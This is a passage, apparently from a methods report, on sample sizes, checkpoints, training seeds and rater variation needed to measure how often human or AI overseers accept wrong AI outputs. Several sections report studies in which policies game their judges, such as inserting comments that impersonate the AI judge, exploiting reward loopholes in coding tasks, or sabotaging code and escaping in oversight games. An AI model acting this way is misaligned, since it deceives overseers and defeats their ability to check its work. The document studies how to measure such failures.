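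Few people have strong reasons to expect false acceptance to follow a straight line. It might stay flat until policies reach some level of skill and then climb. With only two checkpoints, an experimenter can't distinguish this from a steady rise or tell whether one of the checkpoints is unusual. The 784 judgments are therefore the number needed to detect a slope when the experimenter already knows the trend's shape.

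If the available checkpoints cover only 0.25 to 0.75 on the strength scale, the assisted rate rises by 0.05 between them instead of 0.10, and the experiment needs four times as many judgments. For an interaction, the loss of power can be even larger, because both factors may have too narrow a range. In *Statistical Difficulties of Detecting Interactions and Moderator Effects*, McClelland and Judd (1993) simulated studies with 100 observations each and the same true interaction. When both factors took only their extreme values, 74% of the simulated studies detected the interaction. When both were spread over the range and concentrated near the middle, as they often are in surveys, 9% did. Assistance is either on or off, so an oversight experiment already has one factor at its extremes, and only the range of policy strength can be too narrow.

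### Why interactions cost more

In the table, detecting a change in benefit takes four times as many judgments as detecting an assisted slope of the same size. Extra noise in the estimate doubles the number, and the unassisted arm, which the test of the assisted slope doesn't need, doubles it again. Someone who is already running two equal arms needs only the first doubling. With 392 judgments in each of four cells, 1,568 in all, the test of the assisted slope has 80% power and the test of the change in benefit has 51%. Doubling every cell raises the latter to 80%.

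Simonsohn published the same figures on Data Colada in 2014 for a common sequence in psychology, where one experiment demonstrates an effect and the next shows that some condition removes it. The second experiment needs twice as many people per cell as the first and four times as many in total. If it keeps the first experiment's cell size, power drops from 80% to 51%. Simonsohn calls these requirements minimums because the condition may only weaken the effect, which would leave a smaller difference to detect.

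The AI critic in the running example is a condition of this kind. Detecting the 0.20 rise in unassisted false acceptance takes only 196 judgments. The number needed to show that the critic changes this slope depends on the size of the change.

| Assisted slope, if the unassisted slope is +0.20 | Change in benefit | Total judgments | Compared with detecting the unassisted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
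| −0.20 (assistance reverses the trend) | 0.40 | 196 | 1 times |
| 0 (assistance stops the trend) | 0.20 | 784 | 4 times |
| +0.10 (assistance halves the trend) | 0.10 | 3,136 | 16 times |
| +0.15 (assistance slows the trend by a quarter) | 0.05 | 12,544 | 64 times |

Detecting an interaction half the size of the original effect takes sixteen times as many judgments. The design multiplies the number by four, and halving the effect size multiplies it by four again.

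Gelman also gets a factor of 16 in a well-known argument, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), though for a slightly different comparison. Half of N people receive a treatment and half do not, and each half contains equal numbers of men and women. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of σ, the average effect of the treatment has a standard error of 2σ/√N. The difference between its effects on men and women has a standard error of 4σ/√N, because it combines four averages, each from a quarter of the people. Gelman then supposes that this difference is half as large as the average effect. With half the size and twice the standard error, the interaction is four times smaller relative to its standard error, so detecting it with the same power takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

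The calculation assumes groups of equal size with the same scatter in each, which is reasonable for yes-or-no verdicts unless the rates are close to 0 or 1. It also takes the main effect to be an average over both groups. In Gelman's simulations with 1,000 data points, the treatment effect had a standard error of 0.63 when averaged over both groups and 0.89 in one group alone, while the interaction had a standard error of 1.26 in both cases. If the main effect is measured in only one group of the same study, an interaction half its size needs 8 times the sample. Gelman considers only statistical power with simple averages. Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior expectations, require a different calculation.

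Readers of the post disputed the half-size assumption, and Gelman agreed that the factor of 16 holds for one set of assumptions. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a follow-up to the original post, works through the alternatives. If a treatment has an effect of 15 in one group and 25 in the other, the average is 20, the interaction is 10 and the factor is 16. With effects of 10 and 30 the factor is 4, and with 0 and 40 it is 1. In the running example, the slopes in the two arms average 0.15 and differ by 0.10, so by Gelman's accounting the interaction takes 9 times as many judgments to estimate as the average slope (3,136 against about 348).

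There is no empirical basis yet for assuming that the benefit of assistance changes half as fast as false acceptance, or at any other rate. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) warns against concluding that interactions always need enormous samples, because interactions that reverse an effect can be large and easy to detect. AI judges showed such a reversal in the debate experiments of Khan and colleagues. If human raters behaved the same way, a few hundred judgments might be enough, but it would be rash to plan on that. It is better to choose the smallest change that would affect a decision, such as whether to keep relying on a critic, and to design the experiment with enough power to detect it.

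Underestimating the number of judgments needed can also mislead later research. A study with 80% power for a main effect has 10% power for an interaction half as large, and the interaction estimates that do reach significance are, on average, more than three times the true size. In the running example, someone who spread 784 judgments over four cells to look for a change in benefit of 0.05 would have that 10% power, and the significant increases would average about 0.17. Schweizer and Köppel cite an analysis of 131 replication attempts, mostly in psychology, in which 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. They find low power the most convincing explanation, but measurement error and selective searching through subgroups may also have contributed.

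### The shortage of wrong outputs

All of these totals count judgments of wrong outputs, which strong policies rarely produce. If a policy is right 90% of the time, an experimenter has to draw ten outputs, on average, to get a wrong one. The next table shows what it takes to collect the 392 wrong outputs that each checkpoint needs for the assisted slope, if raters judge every output.

| Policy accuracy | Outputs per wrong one | Outputs for 392 wrong ones | Hours at 3 minutes | Hours at 10 minutes |
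|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 784 | 39 | 131 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 1,307 | 65 | 218 |
| 90% | 10 | 3,920 | 196 | 653 |
| 95% | 20 | 7,840 | 392 | 1,307 |
| 99% | 100 | 39,200 | 1,960 | 6,533 |

If the weakest checkpoint is right half the time and the strongest 90% of the time, the smallest test for divergence takes 4,704 judgments instead of 784, and five-sixths of them are for the strongest checkpoint. That is 235 hours of work at 3 minutes per judgment, or 784 hours at 10 minutes. A test for a change in benefit of 0.10 needs twice as many wrong outputs in each cell and has a second arm, so it takes 18,816 judgments, or 941 to 3,136 hours. Screening outputs by gold label would spare the raters most of this work, but someone would still have to write the questions and establish the correct answers.

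Showing raters equal numbers of outputs from both checkpoints doesn't help. Five-sixths of the wrong outputs would then come from the weak policy, and an uneven split gives less information per wrong output. *Power Analyses for Moderator Effects With (Non)Randomly Varying Slopes* (Dong, Spybrook and colleagues, 2021) derives formulas for trials in schools, in which the information about a difference between two subgroups is proportional to Q(1 − Q), where Q is the share of people in one subgroup. The same term applies to the wrong outputs from two checkpoints. It is 0.25 for an even split and 0.14 for a five-to-one split, so the experiment would need 80% more wrong outputs, about 1,411. To provide them, raters would have to judge 2,352 outputs from each checkpoint, again 4,704 in all.

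The best allocation lies between these two. According to List and colleagues, sample sizes should be inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per observation. Finding a wrong output takes ten draws from the strong policy and two from the weak one, a ratio of five, so the weak policy should supply √5, or about 2.2, times as many wrong outputs. That means 634 wrong outputs from the weak policy and 284 from the strong one, which takes about 4,100 judgments in total. The 13% saving is worth having, but the comparison still needs thousands of judgments.

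The experimenter might instead leave out the checkpoint that needs the most judgments. Assume that accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 90% along the strength scale, and that the experiment stops at a strength of 0.75, where the policy is right 80% of the time. Each wrong output at the upper end now takes five draws to find instead of ten. But the assisted rate rises by only 0.075 over the shorter range, so each checkpoint needs 697 wrong outputs, and the total comes to 4,878 judgments, slightly more than before. If the strongest policy is right 99% of the time, however, including it takes about 40,000 judgments, while stopping at 0.75 takes about 6,700. Stopping there would make any conclusion about the strongest policy depend on extending a straight line beyond the data, and that policy's errors may be the hardest to detect.

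A study can run out of questions before it runs out of money. A policy that is right 90% of the time gives only 100 wrong answers on a test set of 1,000 questions. Assigning several raters to each wrong answer produces more verdicts, but verdicts on the same answer aren't independent. Even fewer questions are usable if the experimenter follows Wen and colleagues and keeps only those that both policies get wrong. With accuracies of 50% and 90%, both policies are wrong on 10% of questions if the weaker one fails wherever the stronger one does, and on 5% if their errors are independent. Finding 392 questions that both get wrong would then take between 3,920 and 7,840 questions with reliable gold labels.

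## How many policy checkpoints does it take?

The sample sizes so far assume that, with enough judgments, every checkpoint's measured false acceptance rate would fall exactly on the trend line. But checkpoints differ in ways other than strength. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that learned to insert comments impersonating the AI judge that scored it. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its outputs contained such comments. A checkpoint that does this will have a higher false acceptance rate than its strength would predict, and judging more of its outputs only measures that higher rate more precisely.

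This scatter of checkpoints around the line is the *checkpoint variance*. Write τ for its standard deviation. The standard error of the slope then has two sources of noise:

standard error of the slope = √[(τ² + p(1 − p)/n) ÷ Sxx]

As before, n is the number of judgments per checkpoint, and Sxx grows with the number of checkpoints and their spread. Increasing n shrinks only the second term in the bracket.

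### The limit on what judgments can do

Suppose τ is 0.05, so checkpoints typically lie about five percentage points off the line. With p = 0.5, the two terms are equal at 100 judgments per checkpoint. Going from 100 judgments to an unlimited number therefore reduces the standard error by only 29%.

Having few checkpoints also makes the test itself more demanding. An experimenter doesn't know τ and has to estimate the scatter from the distances between the checkpoints and the fitted line. Fitting the line uses up two pieces of information, its height and its slope, which leaves K − 2 *degrees of freedom* for estimating the scatter from K checkpoints. With five checkpoints there are three. An estimate based on so little can easily come out too small, so the t-test compensates by requiring a slope 3.18 standard errors from zero for significance, instead of 1.96. For 80% power the true slope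 must be 4.26 standard errors from zero, instead of 2.8. (These multipliers come from the noncentral t distribution, which describes the test when there is a real slope.)

| Evenly spaced checkpoints | Standard errors needed for 80% power | Minimum detectable slope, 100 judgments each | 400 judgments each | Unlimited judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.3 | over 1 | over 1 | over 1 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
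| 10 | 3.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 2.96 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 2.88 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The table is for one arm with τ = 0.05. A rate can't rise by more than 1, so three checkpoints are useless for this test however many judgments they receive. Detecting the running example's assisted slope of 0.10 takes at least 24 evenly spaced checkpoints, even with unlimited judgments. The earlier plan of five checkpoints with 314 judgments each had 80% power when every checkpoint lay on the line, but it has only about 17% with τ = 0.05.

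With two checkpoints, there are no degrees of freedom left to estimate the scatter. Suppose the experimenter ignores the scatter and tests the slope against the noise in the judgments alone. With 392 judgments at each checkpoint, the smallest plan in the previous section, the slope would be significant 38% of the time when there was no trend, instead of the intended 5%. With 4,000 judgments at each checkpoint, the rate would be 76%. Extra judgments make the problem worse because they reduce the noise in the judgments but not the scatter, so a difference caused by scatter is more likely to pass as a trend.

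Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they randomize whole clinics or villages instead of individual patients. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) explain in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials with a fixed number of clusters* that a fixed number of clusters limits how small a difference a trial can detect, no matter how many people each cluster contains. The limit matters even when clusters are very similar. According to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, a trial with five clusters per arm cannot reach 80% power for an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation if differences between clusters account for more than 1.9% of the total variance. In the running example, a τ of 0.05 accounts for only about 1% of the variance in individual verdicts, but the assisted slope of 0.10 is also a smaller effect, about a fifth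 of a standard deviation, so the example is close to the same limit.

Evaluators of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, find a similar limit. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) separated the variation in agents' scores into parts due to the model, the task and the scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably a benchmark ranks models. Adding even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097, because the benchmarks tested each model with only a few scaffolds.

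### What cancels between the arms

Some checkpoint scatter affects both arms equally. In the running example, the trend lines for a checkpoint of strength 0.5 pass through 0.50 for unassisted false acceptance, 0.35 for assisted false acceptance and 0.15 for the benefit. Suppose this checkpoint's errors are unusually persuasive and raise both rates by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.40. The benefit is still on its trend line at 0.15, but the assisted rate is 0.05 above its trend line.

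Having both arms judge the same outputs therefore removes the shared scatter from the benefit slope. It also removes luck in the choice of outputs, since an unusually hard batch is hard in both arms. The shared scatter remains in the assisted slope because, by the identity, that slope equals the unassisted slope minus the benefit slope, and the unassisted rate still contains the scatter. Hardy and colleagues make the same distinction for agents. A scaffold affects the ranking of models when it suits some better than others, but not when it helps them all equally.

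The scatter cancels only partly if the critic works better on some checkpoints than on others. For example, it might reliably catch one checkpoint's fabricated quotations but miss another's algebra mistakes. If the two arms' scatter has correlation r, the benefit's standard deviation around its trend line is τ√[2(1 − r)], which is smaller than τ when r is above 0.5.

With r = 0.8, ten checkpoints and unlimited judgments, the minimum detectable slope is 0.10 for the benefit and 0.16 for assisted false acceptance. The benefit trend is therefore easier to detect, whereas without checkpoint variance, detecting a change in the benefit took four times as many judgments as detecting one in assisted false acceptance. At 400 judgments per cell, the minimum detectable slope is still smaller for the benefit, at 0.15 against 0.18. A study could thus show that assistance is improving without being able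 to tell whether it is improving fast enough.

### Why one training run is not enough

The way to get 20 checkpoints with the least compute is to save one training run 20 times, but these checkpoints aren't independent. Two saved a few steps apart are nearly the same model and will lie on the same side of the line, so the scatter looks smaller than it is and the standard error comes out too low.

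A more serious problem is that the whole run may be unusual. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and the outputs the policy tries. A number called the *seed* fixes these choices. If one seed leads a policy to a persuasive trick early, that run will have a steep slope, while a run with the same settings and a different seed may have a shallow one. Saving more checkpoints from one run makes the estimate of its slope more precise but doesn't show how much other runs would differ.

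*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives a sense of how large these differences are. Wang trained two small policies on school math problems, using a fixed AI judge's approval as the reward. The study had 42 runs across 12 policy-judge pairs, with two to four seeds per pair. The main measure was the judge's false acceptance rate, rescaled so that 0 is the rate before training and 1 means the judge accepts every wrong answer.

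In steps 101 to 150, each run's rate is calculated from roughly a thousand wrong answers or more, so little of the remaining variation is sampling noise. Wang's confidence intervals for differences between pairs imply that runs of the same pair had a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 to 0.10. That is about 0.02 to 0.07 on the original scale of false acceptance, so τ = 0.05 is a reasonable assumption for AI judges of small policies. The human studies described earlier give no comparable figure.

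Runs also differed in speed. Wang recorded the step at which the rescaled rate reached one half. When the smaller policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter judge from the OLMo family, all four runs reached it between steps 22 and 26. Against a Qwen judge of the same size, one run reached it at step 119, and the other three ended without reaching it, two at step 150 and one at step 250. The Qwen runs were leveling off just below one half, so small differences in their rates greatly changed when, or whether, they crossed it. The same problem can arise with any slowly rising trend if an experimenter measures when it crosses a threshold instead of measuring the rate itself.

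Experiments with more seeds confirm that the timing is hard to estimate precisely. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained coding models in settings with loopholes that let a program earn the reward without solving the task. They recorded when at least half of a model's outputs used a loophole. They ran each of eight training recipes ten times, then repeatedly split each recipe's runs into two groups of five. The two groups' medians differed by about 24% on average.

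Other measurements vary much less. In *WinDOM* (2026), three reinforcement learning runs from the same starting model, which locates items on a computer screen, differed in accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the test set. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that one measure varied widely and another did not in the same 35-billion-parameter model. Accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the data or training changes under study, but the model's written reasoning was entirely in Greek, as intended, with all three seeds. Variation in one measure is therefore a poor guide to variation in another, so a planner needs a pilot study of false acceptance itself.

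Checkpoints near the end of a single run can give an early indication, with little extra compute, of which measures are noisy. In *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a science test varied by up to 1.7 percentage points across its last 30 checkpoints. The researchers also trained 20 models that differed only in their starting values or the order of their data. Benchmarks with more scatter between the final checkpoints also had more scatter between these models (R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order), though this doesn't mean the two kinds of scatter are equal in size. *Signal and Noise* also found that averaging several checkpoints made predictions more reliable. An oversight experiment could do the same without extra judgments by drawing each strength's outputs from several neighboring checkpoints. That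 would reduce the scatter within a run but not the differences between runs.

Suppose the true slopes of different runs have a standard deviation of 0.05 around their average, and that raters measure each run's slope perfectly. Three runs could then detect an average slope as small as 0.16, five runs 0.08 and ten runs 0.05. Detecting the running example's slope of 0.10 would take five runs. A single run could show what happened in that run, but it could not test the average slope.

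Kenton and colleagues had fewer repeats than this for some of their comparisons. They trained a Gemini policy on difficult math problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the policy's solution, while with debate it also read a critique by a second copy of the policy. In the baseline, the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the correct answers, but with debate they stayed informative for much longer. The team did three baseline runs with different seeds, four debate runs, and one run with the correct answers as the reward. The debate runs differed in the critic's word limit or prompt, so none was an exact repeat of another.

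Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% in the baseline. The researchers put the probability that debate was better at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same question as independent. Pooling the outputs of all runs also ignores differences between runs. If each run counts as one observation, comparing three runs with four has 80% power only for differences of about 2.7 times the standard deviation between runs. The gap of 2.1 points would be large enough only if that standard deviation were less than 0.8 points. The loss of accuracy after the baseline's peak is better supported, since Kenton and colleagues also found that the judge got worse in other experiments, including one in which they weakened it further.

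Wang's 42 runs also cover only 12 pairs of policy and judge, too few to separate two explanations of how quickly and deeply a judge is fooled. One is the gap in capability between policy and judge. The other is the quality of the judge alone, which Wang measured by how well its scores separated right from wrong answers before training. Over the 12 pairs, the final level of false acceptance had a correlation of −0.69 with judge quality (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). The difference between the two correlations has an interval from −0.95 to 0.00, and even that is too narrow, because the pairs share judges and policies. The results therefore don't establish that judge quality matters and the gap doesn't, and more answers from the same 12 pairs would have done little to settle the question.

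### Ends of the scale or points between

For a straight-line trend, the two ends of the scale are still the best place for checkpoints. Two checkpoints in total are too few, but several separate runs at each end make it possible to measure the scatter. Each of the following plans has 80% power to detect the assisted slope of 0.10 if τ is 0.05 and every checkpoint comes from its own training run.

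| Checkpoints | Placement | Judgments per checkpoint | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Evenly spaced | 372 | 11,160 |
| 48 | Evenly spaced | 97 | 4,656 |
| 12 | 6 at each end | 416 | 4,992 |
| 20 | 10 at each end | 79 | 1,580 |
| 20 | 8 at each end, 4 halfway | 122 | 2,440 |

Going from 12 checkpoints to 20 at the ends takes eight more runs and cuts the number of judgments by more than two-thirds. Eight extra runs are affordable for small policies. Wang needed 2.5 to 4.4 hours on a high-end graphics processor for each set of four runs, and the 325 runs in the dataset from Deng and colleagues took about 28 hours each. For a company's largest models, eight extra runs may cost far more than the raters.

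When every run starts from the same model, the runs share a single weakest checkpoint. The experimenter can then estimate how false acceptance changes in runs from that model, but needs other starting models to generalize beyond it.

The shape of a trend can't be seen from its first and last checkpoints alone, and studies with AI judges suggest that trends are rarely linear. On 324 problems that both policies had always got wrong before training, Wang found that the smaller policy's rescaled false acceptance rose early and then flattened with both the weakest and the strongest of three Qwen judges. Its averages over the first 50, next 50 and last 50 steps were 0.66, 0.94 and 0.98 with the weakest judge, and 0.12, 0.32 and 0.37 with the strongest. In the baseline runs of Kenton and colleagues, the policy's accuracy rose and then fell, so comparing only the start with the finish would have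 missed both the peak and the decline.

A sudden jump in one run can also mislead. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition and counting with hundreds of seeds. As model size increased, performance rose steadily with some seeds and jumped with others, although the data and settings were the same. This happened because some models of intermediate size had learned the skill and others had not. The share that had learned it grew gradually with size, but a single seed could switch groups between one size and the next.

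Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a half-billion-parameter language model after resetting its last layer and retraining it 80 times. With one mix of training data, some versions scored near zero on a multiple-choice exam because they never learned the answer format, while others scored 25% or more. If false acceptance behaves like this, scatter will be largest near the threshold, and the formula's single τ will be wrong. Two or three seeds at one strength could all land in the same group by chance.

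For predicting how performance changes with model size, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) recommends training more models that differ in both size and seed, instead of several seeds at one size. This makes sense when the shape of the curve matters most. An experimenter who mainly wants to know whether false acceptance rises should put most runs at the ends and a few between them. The last plan in the table does this, but its four middle checkpoints are enough to detect only large bends. If assisted false acceptance stayed at 0.30 up to the midpoint and then climbed to 0.40, the rate at the midpoint would be 0.05 below a straight line between the ends, and the plan would have about 24% power to detect this difference.

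In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) allowed for plateaus from the start. They had 14 language models (13 in Debate and Wargames) play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an adversary. Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. (In the Elo system, which is used in chess, a higher-rated player is expected to win more often.) The researchers then fitted curves relating these ratings to the models' general ability. The most flexible curve is flat while a model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line, and is flat again once further ability no longer helps. They also fitted simpler versions with one plateau or none, and chose among them with a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters.

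| Game | Overseer's rating as ability increases | Adversary's rating as ability increases |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia (find the hidden killer) | Rises more steeply | Rises |
| Debate (judge two opposing debaters) | Rises | Flat |
| Backdoor Code (spot sabotage in a program) | Rises slightly | Rises steeply |
| Wargames (keep an AI from escaping) | Rises | Mostly flat |

The adversary gains faster than the overseer only in Backdoor Code, and that is because stronger models more often wrote sabotage that worked. Their working sabotage was no more likely to escape detection than that of weaker models, so the false acceptance rate would have been roughly flat.

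Engels and colleagues calculated bootstrap confidence intervals for the ratings but discuss the slopes without intervals, so it is hard to tell how reliably the slopes differ between the four games. They also use the fitted lines to predict how often oversight would succeed against an adversary 400 Elo points above the overseer in general ability. The estimates range from 9.4% in Wargames to 51.7% in Debate. But the 14 models span only 274 points, so these predictions extrapolate beyond the data and depend on the trends not leveling off.

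### What to use as the strength axis

Policy strength has no natural unit, and the choice of unit can change the conclusion. Training steps are the simplest measure, and the experimenter knows them exactly, but they are comparable only between runs with the same settings. Kenton and colleagues trained the debate policy with a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and used only half of each debate batch to train it to write solutions. After the same number of steps, the debate policy had therefore had less training on the task, which could partly explain why it seemed less prone to fooling the judge.

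*KL divergence* measures how much a policy's probabilities for different outputs have changed since training began. It allows for runs that move at different speeds, but it counts every change, including harmless changes of format. In Wang's first eight runs, the time until the judge was fooled seemed to depend only on the judge when measured in training steps, but on both the judge and the policy when measured in KL divergence. The weakest and strongest judges differed by a factor of 3 to 4.5 in steps but about 2.5 in KL divergence. Wang then committed to steps as the axis before starting the next stage. Choosing the axis in advance prevents an experimenter from picking the one that gives the preferred answer, and plotting the other as well shows whether the result depends on that choice.

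A benchmark score is closer to what most people mean by capability and works for unrelated models. It fails when training makes outputs more persuasive without making them more accurate. None of Wang's 12 pairs gained more than 0.04 in accuracy on new problems, averaged over seeds, even though the judges accepted more and more answers. Wen and colleagues likewise found that RLHF barely changed correctness. Such checkpoints would have almost the same position on an accuracy axis, so a slope would mean very little.

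Benchmark scores also contain sampling error, which flattens the measured slope. Some checkpoints look stronger than they are and others weaker, so the points spread out sideways and the best-fitting line tilts toward the horizontal. If the errors are random, the measured slope is on average the true slope multiplied by

variance of true strength ÷ (variance of true strength + variance of the error)

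Suppose five checkpoints have true accuracies evenly spaced from 50% to 60%, and a 200-question test measures each one. The true accuracies have a variance of 0.00125, and so does the sampling error at an accuracy near 50%, so the expected slope is half its true size. The errors also double the variance of the measured accuracies. This lowers the slope's standard error, but only partly offsets the smaller slope, so an experiment needs about twice as many judgments to detect it. If the true accuracies ran from 50% to 90%, the slope would shrink by at most 6%. Rating more outputs doesn't reduce this shrinkage, but a longer benchmark or a wider range of policies does. When both arms use the same checkpoints, their slopes shrink by the same proportion, which weakens the evidence for divergence but doesn't reverse its direction.

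Engels and colleagues measured general ability by Elo ratings from ChatbotArena. The published margins of error are within 8 points, and by the same formula, errors of that size would shrink a slope over these 14 models by less than 1%. A larger risk is that the ratings measure something other than general ability. If they were typically off by 40 points from a model's real ability, the slope would shrink by about a quarter.

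Arena ratings have a further drawback for studies of false acceptance because they come from visitors' votes. A model that argues persuasively for wrong answers may win votes and also get more of its errors past raters. False acceptance would then rise with Elo even if more capable models were no harder to judge. Unlike random error, this would make the slope too steep.

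## How much do differences between raters add to the number needed?

Raters differ, as checkpoints do, and judging more outputs doesn't remove this variation either. Suppose a stronger policy raises false acceptance by 5 points in some raters and by 35 in others. A study of ten raters might by chance include mostly the second kind and report a trend much steeper than the average across raters.

Raters differ in four ways that matter here. *Leniency* is a tendency to accept outputs whether they are right or wrong. *Ability* is skill at telling right outputs from wrong ones. *Susceptibility* is how steeply a rater's false acceptance rises with policy strength. *Gain from assistance* is how much assistance helps a rater. Leniency and ability are easy to confuse because both change the false acceptance rate.

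### Leniency or lost ability?

Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each output gives the rater some amount of evidence that the output is correct, and that the rater accepts it if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Correct outputs give more evidence on average, but the two distributions overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the distributions in units of their spread. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas:

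d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of correct outputs that the rater accepts, and F is the false acceptance rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A lenient rater has a negative c.

In the running example, unassisted false acceptance rises from 0.40 to 0.60. If raters accept 80% of the weakest checkpoint's correct outputs, this rise could happen in at least three ways.

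| | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest checkpoint | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Strongest, if raters only become more lenient | 91% | 60% | 1.09 | −0.80 |
| Strongest, if only wrong outputs become more convincing | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Strongest, if only sensitivity falls | 63% | 60% | 0.08 | −0.29 |

Stricter instructions might solve the problem if raters have only become more lenient, because they can still tell right from wrong as well as before. If wrong outputs have become more convincing, stricter instructions would mostly make raters reject more correct outputs. The criterion is a poor guide to which has happened, because it falls even when only the wrong outputs change. It is measured from the midpoint between correct and wrong outputs, which moves while the rater's threshold stays the same.

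The experiment therefore has to include correct outputs. Distinguishing a 91% acceptance rate for correct outputs from an 80% rate with 80% power requires about 153 of them at each checkpoint, and strong policies produce plenty. An experimenter who screens outputs by gold label to save time should still keep some correct ones, partly because raters who see only errors will soon learn to reject everything. The assisted arm also needs correct outputs, because a critic that only made raters more suspicious could lower false acceptance from 0.40 to 0.30 at the weakest checkpoint. That would look like an assistance benefit of 0.10, but acceptance of correct outputs would also fall, from 80% to 72%.

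The figures published by Wen and colleagues can be used for a rough check for leniency. Approval counts every accepted output, while the error rate counts accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. If the share of correct outputs stays the same, the change in accepted correct outputs is half of (change in approval − change in error rate). For the programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so acceptance of correct programs hardly changed. On the reading questions, accepted correct outputs rose by 1 point (as a share of all outputs) with the general reward and fell by about 5 with the task-specific one. RLHF barely changed the share of correct outputs, and each point of increase in that share would add only half a point to these estimates. Greater leniency alone would have raised acceptance of correct outputs too, so it doesn't explain the results.

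*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the same scheme for people who receive advice from an AI, and treats accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. It counts only cases where the person's own decision differed from the advice. A false acceptance rate also includes errors that raters would have made without seeing the model's argument.

How much people differ in leniency and ability seems to depend on the task. Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023), in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, analyzed more than 45,000 judgments of whether a message was a lie. Differences between judges explained 12% of the variance in their verdicts, because some were more trusting than others, but less than 0.01% of the variance in accuracy. Differences between messages explained 21% of the variance in accuracy.

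In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), by contrast, people who tried to recognize AI-generated videos had an average sensitivity of 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.75. Their criterion, which reflects leniency, had a standard deviation of 0.41. But each person judged only 18 videos. If half of the videos were AI-generated, chance accounts for more than half of the variance in sensitivity, and the true standard deviations are about 0.5 for sensitivity and 0.3 for the criterion. Near a false acceptance rate of 0.40, raters' rates would then have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points from differences in sensitivity alone and 12 from differences in leniency alone.

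### Which differences cancel?

Much of this spread cancels if every rater judges outputs from every checkpoint in both arms. A rater who is 12 points too lenient at every checkpoint shifts the whole trend line up by 12 points without changing its slope.

| Difference between raters | Unassisted slope | Assisted slope | Change in benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
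| Ability | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
| Susceptibility, if equal in both arms | Remains | Remains | Cancels |
| Gain from assistance, if constant | Absent | Cancels | Cancels |
| Gain from assistance that changes with policy strength | Absent | Remains | Remains |

The cancellation is only approximate for rates. Suppose a stronger policy shifts the evidence for wrong outputs by the same amount for everyone, enough to take an average rater from 40% to 60%. A strict rater who starts at 10% would rise only to 22%. *Rating the Raters* (2026) works in log-odds, where a constant shift is easier to represent. It applies a general rating model to hateful comments and gives each rater one *severity*, which moves all their ratings by the same amount. A single severity can represent a rater's leniency, but modeling susceptibility also requires a separate slope for each rater.

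If each rater sees only one condition, none of the differences between raters cancel. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, compare the two designs for a study comparing two types of scan. When every radiologist read both types, 8 radiologists and 134 patients were enough, for 2,144 readings. When a separate group read each type, the study needed 20 radiologists, 135 patients and 2,700 readings.

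Radiology also has the best evidence on how unevenly people gain from AI help. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays. They measured the gain as the fall in error on a scale from 0 to 100, corrected for noise. The half who gained most improved by 0.47 on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36. The overall average gain was therefore close to zero, while the differences between radiologists were several times larger.

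Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists gained from AI assistance. Neither did unassisted skill, once Yu and colleagues measured skill and gain on separate sets of patients. When they used the same patients for both, less skilled radiologists falsely appeared to gain more, because someone who does badly by chance without help will usually do better the next time, with or without the AI. An oversight study that sorts raters by skill also needs to measure skill and gain on separate sets of cases.

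*AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a review, reports that less experienced readers generally did gain the most from AI assistance. The readers it covered included junior doctors and emergency physicians, whereas Yu and colleagues studied only radiologists, so experience may matter when skill varies more widely. In an oversight study, a result from expert raters may therefore not apply to crowdworkers.

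### How many raters does the assisted slope need?

Let σ be the standard deviation of raters' true slopes in the assisted arm. If R raters each judge m wrong outputs at the weakest checkpoint and m at the strongest, then

standard error of the average slope = √[(σ² + 2p(1 − p)/m) ÷ R]

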